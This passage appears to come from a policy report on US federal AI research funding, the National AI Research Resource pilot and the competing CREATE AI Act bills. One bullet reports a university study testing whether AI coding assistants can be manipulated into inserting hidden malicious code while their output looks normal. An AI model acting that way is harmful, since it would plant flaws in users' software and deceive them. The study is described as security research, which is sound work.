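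These objections are not equally strong when applied to AI. A tax credit makes research cheaper for companies but lets them choose the subject, so it does little for work with no commercial payoff. It also reduces government revenue, so it doesn't address the worry about debt. Lighter regulation may speed up product development, but it doesn't fund basic research. The debt is a real constraint on a $32 billion program, but much less of one on spending at current levels.

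CRS counted $23.6 billion in private US investment in AI in 2020, and CSIS puts the 2024 figure at over $109 billion, about 33 times the $3.3 billion that agencies outside the Defense Department had for AI research in FY2025. Much of the private money pays for building and selling products, so these figures overstate private spending on research, but companies can afford to build the largest models without federal help. CRS raised the option of using partnerships to draw private money into public research, as some of the AI institutes already do.

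Whether more federal money would buy good research depends partly on the quality of the proposals agencies now reject. According to the House Science Committee, NSF's then-director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, told Congress in 2021 that the agency was funding only half of the proposals it considered worth supporting. That figure covered all of NSF's fields. A similar figure for AI proposals alone would give Congress a better basis for setting a budget than either of the two targets.

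## The National AI Research Resource and the bills to make it permanent

Modern AI research takes more computing and data than most universities can afford. The NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), the study that Congress ordered in the 2020 Act, concluded that large companies, national laboratories and well-funded universities had most of the access to these resources, and that the gap was growing. It cited an estimate that training a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) cost about $1.6 million. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters.

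The task force thought this gap was drawing top researchers out of universities and into a few companies. It also meant fewer people could work on topics such as bias, auditing and safety.

### The 2023 plan

The task force recommended that NSF host NAIRR, though only by majority vote. NSF would pay an independent, nongovernmental organization to run the web portal, train users and allocate computing time. The head of the National AI Initiative Office would chair a committee of senior officials from several agencies, which would set the overall direction. Task force members worried that if one agency ran everything, NAIRR would neglect researchers funded by other agencies.

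Supercomputing centers, cloud companies and data repositories would provide most of the computers as "resource providers", and several agencies would fund them. The operating organization would not own these computers.

The main users would be researchers, teachers and students in the United States. They would have to belong to a university, nonprofit, government agency or federally funded research center, or to a small business with a federal research grant.

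The plan's budget covers six years:

| Item | Cost | Yearly pattern |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Resource providers | $2,250 million | $375 million a year |
| Operating organization | $370 million | $70 million in year one, then $60 million |
| Outside evaluation | $30 million | $5 million a year |
| Total | $2,650 million | about $440 million a year |

The task force put the total at $2.6 billion. Agencies would choose new providers every two years, with $750 million per round, and each provider would serve for up to six years.

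To estimate the cost, the NAIRR Task Force started from one agency's spending on advanced computing between FY2016 and FY2021 and adjusted it for unmet demand. Serving about 19,000 users would have cost just over $1 billion, or about $53,000 per user over six years. That is enough for ordinary academic projects but nowhere near enough to train a leading model. At that rate, $2.25 billion would cover roughly 42,000 users, and fewer after paying for data and training materials. The estimate relies on prices and usage from before the generative AI boom, so it's a poor guide to what the same plan would cost today.

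### The pilot

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 gave NSF 90 days to launch a NAIRR pilot. NSF opened it on January 24, 2024, a year after the task force issued its plan. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the pilot continued. NSF already had the authority to fund research computing, so it probably didn't need the order to keep the pilot going. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 backed the pilot and recommended more resources from companies and a lean organization to run NAIRR in the long term.

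NSF lists 13 other federal agencies and 28 nongovernmental partners. The Department of Energy offered time on its Summit supercomputer, and NIH offered biomedical data and computing platforms. NASA, the Department of Agriculture and others offered datasets. Nvidia pledged $30 million in support, including $24 million of cloud computing, and Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits. These two companies account for nearly nine tenths of the pledges with a dollar value, which total about $57 million. Many other partners offered software, training or access to models without stating a dollar value.

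This is a list of promises, and some are out of date. For example, the Department of Energy retired Summit in November 2024. A list of what each partner delivered would be more useful.

Researchers apply through the pilot's web portal, which lists the available computing systems, cloud services, datasets and models. Successful applicants receive an allocation, a set amount of time or credit on a particular system. Teachers can request resources for their classes. NIH and the Department of Energy lead a separate part of the pilot, which tests secure ways to work with sensitive data such as health records.

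By early 2026, the pilot had supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students, according to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*. In September, NSF reported more than 800 research projects. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) gave a figure of about 900, but that includes educators as well as research teams.

Two projects show the range of the work:

- At the University of Louisiana at Lafayette, researchers tested whether someone could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting hidden malicious code while their output still looked normal. They found that this kind of attack was a real risk.
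- A team at Cornell built KnotGym, a simulated environment where AI systems tie and untie knots. The systems did well at simple untying but got worse as the knots became more complex.

NSF believes that many teams would have found their research difficult or impossible without NAIRR. That is plausible for a university like Lafayette, but NSF's examples don't show what these teams would have done otherwise. The task force had asked for an outside evaluator and for estimates of what would have happened without NAIRR. One way to estimate this is to follow up with applicants who narrowly missed an allocation.

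### The operations center and the regional hubs

NSF asked for proposals for a permanent operations center in September 2025, with a deadline of February 4, 2026, according to its *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025). It announced the winner a year after the call. Bruch reported that the San Diego Supercomputer Center will lead the operations center, working with the Texas Advanced Computing Center, and receive $35 million over five years. Dan Stanzione, who heads the Texas center, served on the task force.

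The operations center has much the same job as the operating organization in the 2023 plan. It will build a single portal, coordinate the resource providers, support users and take over suitable functions from the pilot. It has about $7 million a year, whereas the task force budgeted at least $60 million. The award pays for staff and services, so the computing still has to come from agencies, universities and companies.

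The regional hubs are a separate NSF program. In early 2026, NSF was exploring "regional NAIRR hubs" that would combine computing with hands-on teaching. On August 4, it announced the $100 million State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs program. The hubs will connect researchers to new computing systems that draw on contributions from states, research institutions, companies and philanthropy, although NSF doesn't require applicants to match its money. The operations center will coordinate with the hubs.

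The first proposals were due on November 4, 2026, according to NSF's *U.S. National Science Foundation State and Regional Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Hubs* (2026), so the hubs are unlikely to serve many researchers before 2027. Even counting the hubs as part of NAIRR, the two programs total $135 million, about 5% of the task force's budget. That total excludes the pilot's costs and the value of existing federal supercomputers.

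### Four versions of the CREATE AI Act

NSF has built all this without a law that establishes NAIRR, so a future NSF director or President could end it without asking Congress. The CREATE AI Act would make that harder by writing NAIRR into the 2020 Act.

Senators Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, and Todd Young, a Republican, introduced the first version with two colleagues in July 2023. The U.S. Senate's *CREATE AI Act of 2023* (2024) contains both that text and the shorter one that the Senate Commerce Committee replaced it with. The committee reported the bill on December 17, 2024, and it expired when that Congress ended less than three weeks later.

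Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Don Beyer, a Democrat, introduced H.R. 2385, the U.S. House of Representatives' *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025), the following March. The House Science Committee replaced its whole text and approved the result 29 to 0 on June 25, 2026. The replacement text appears in a draft from three days earlier, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026). The four original senators had introduced S. 4441, the U.S. Senate's *CREATE AI Act* (2026), on April 29.

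| | S. 2714 (2023 text) | H.R. 2385 (as introduced) | House substitute (2026) | S. 4441 (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | Within a year | Within a year | If NSF finds the pilot successful | Within a year |
| Who sets direction | NSF and an interagency group chaired by OSTP | Same as 2023 | NSF, in coordination with the interagency AI committee | An office within NSF |
| Who runs it | A nongovernmental organization | Same as 2023 | NSF may choose a nongovernmental organization | NSF, which may delegate tasks |
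| Private contributions | In kind | In kind, plus cash, services and property | In kind | In kind |
| Foreign restrictions | Bars people who work for China, Iran, North Korea or Russia | Same as 2023 | Bars organizations that operate in a "foreign country of concern" | Same as 2023 |
| Authorized amount | None | None | None | None |

All four bills cover roughly the same users as the 2023 plan and require a free tier of access. S. 4441 adds Congress and the courts. It would also let the directors of NSF and OSTP approve other organizations, apparently including some based abroad, as long as the individual user is in the United States.

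The bills have become less ambitious. Draft legislation from the NAIRR Task Force required at least one large supercomputer for machine learning, but none of the four bills does. The 2023 bill and H.R. 2385 as introduced would have reserved a "significant percentage" of computing for projects on subjects such as safety, security and privacy, but neither 2026 text does. Dropping this requirement matters less than it might seem, because projects on any other topic could also use the reserved share if shown to be in the public interest.

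Both 2026 texts also drop the independent assessment of NAIRR. This matters most in the House substitute, where NAIRR's permanent status depends on whether the pilot was "successful". The substitute doesn't define success or set a deadline for deciding. NSF, which runs the pilot, would alone decide, so its director could approve NAIRR on weak evidence or block it by never making the finding. The substitute also identifies the pilot by citing Executive Order 14110, which is no longer in force. This probably does no legal harm, since it is clear which pilot is meant.

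The two earlier bills required minimum cybersecurity standards for everyone who interacts with NAIRR. They also required compliance with a 2021 presidential memorandum on protecting federally funded research from foreign interference. S. 4441 keeps the memorandum requirement but not the cybersecurity standards. The House substitute relies on existing research-security laws and limits NAIRR's staff to US citizens, nationals and permanent residents.

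The earlier bills excluded individuals who work for certain governments, but the substitute's rule on foreign operations excludes whole organizations. Read literally, the rule could shut out every researcher at New York University because the university has a campus in Shanghai. The text doesn't define "operate". Congress could avoid this result by adding a definition or by returning to a restriction on individuals.

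Neither H.R. 2385 nor S. 4441 appears to have reached a floor vote by early December 2026. Like the other pending AI bills, both will expire if they are not law by January 3, 2027. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text, but it gets a new number and has to go through committee again, even if an earlier vote on it was unanimous. It would be quicker to add NAIRR to a larger bill that has to pass, as Congress did with the 2020 Act.

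### Arguments over a permanent NAIRR

The best argument for NAIRR is that it widens access. Companies have little reason to pay outsiders to look for flaws in their products, and the Lafayette project shows that a university without a famous AI laboratory can do that work. A permanent program would also let universities plan courses and multi-year projects around it.

Competition with China is a weaker argument, at least as the task force made it. Its members noted that China had overtaken the United States in citations of AI journal articles and filed far more AI patent applications. These figures don't show that a lack of computing held American researchers back. The plan's $440 million a year is also tiny compared with the $109 billion that private investors put into US AI in 2024. NAIRR could still help the United States compete by training more people, but that benefit is slower and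 less certain.

The full plan would cost about 13% of what agencies outside the Defense Department had for AI research in FY2025. Whether that is too much depends on how researchers would otherwise spend the money. Many would spend part of their grants on computing anyway, and a shared system can keep expensive machines busy, which small university clusters often can't.

NAIRR also overlaps with other programs. NSF already funds national supercomputers and data platforms, the Department of Energy has its own systems, and the new hubs will add more. The NAIRR Task Force designed NAIRR to connect these resources, and the choice of two existing supercomputing centers to run operations fits that design. A single portal would reduce duplication for users but would not stop agencies from buying similar machines, which is partly why the task force wanted agencies to plan together. The House substitute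 has NSF coordinate with the interagency committee, a weaker form of joint planning, while S. 4441 leaves coordination to an office within NSF.

Dependence on company donations is a more serious problem. Donors can decide what kind of research they support. NSF lists an offer from Anthropic to give ten researchers access to its Claude model for projects related to climate change, and one from OpenAI of up to $1 million in credits for work on safety, evaluations and social effects. Companies can also end their support, and researchers who study a donor's products may hesitate to publish unfavorable findings. But the most capable models belong to companies, so some research is impossible without their cooperation. Public money for basic computing would reduce the risk while still allowing donations. Congress could also require donors to accept independent publication of the results.

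The largest risk comes from the bills' lack of dollar amounts. Without an authorized amount to guide appropriators, NSF may have to fund NAIRR by cutting research grants. Paying for the whole 2023 plan would take 5% of NSF's FY2026 budget, or 11% of the President's much smaller request for FY2027. The task force tried to prevent this by asking Congress to divide the money for resource providers among several agencies. The bills allow other agencies to contribute but don't require them to pay a set share. Supporters can argue that a bill without dollar amounts is easier to pass, and the 29 to 0 vote suggests they are right. The appropriations committees would then have to solve the funding problem.

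### What CRS covers

The Congressional Research Service reports cover only the beginning of this history. R46795 came out in May 2021, a month before the task force began work, so it could describe the study Congress had ordered but not the resulting plan. R47644 came out in August 2023, after the plan and the first Senate bill but before the pilot.

Each CRS bill summary describes one version of a bill. A summary of H.R. 2385 as introduced would mention cash donations and an interagency group chaired by OSTP, but the House committee has removed both from the bill. CRS's list of AI products currently includes neither a public comparison of the House and Senate bills nor an independent estimate of what a permanent NAIRR would cost.
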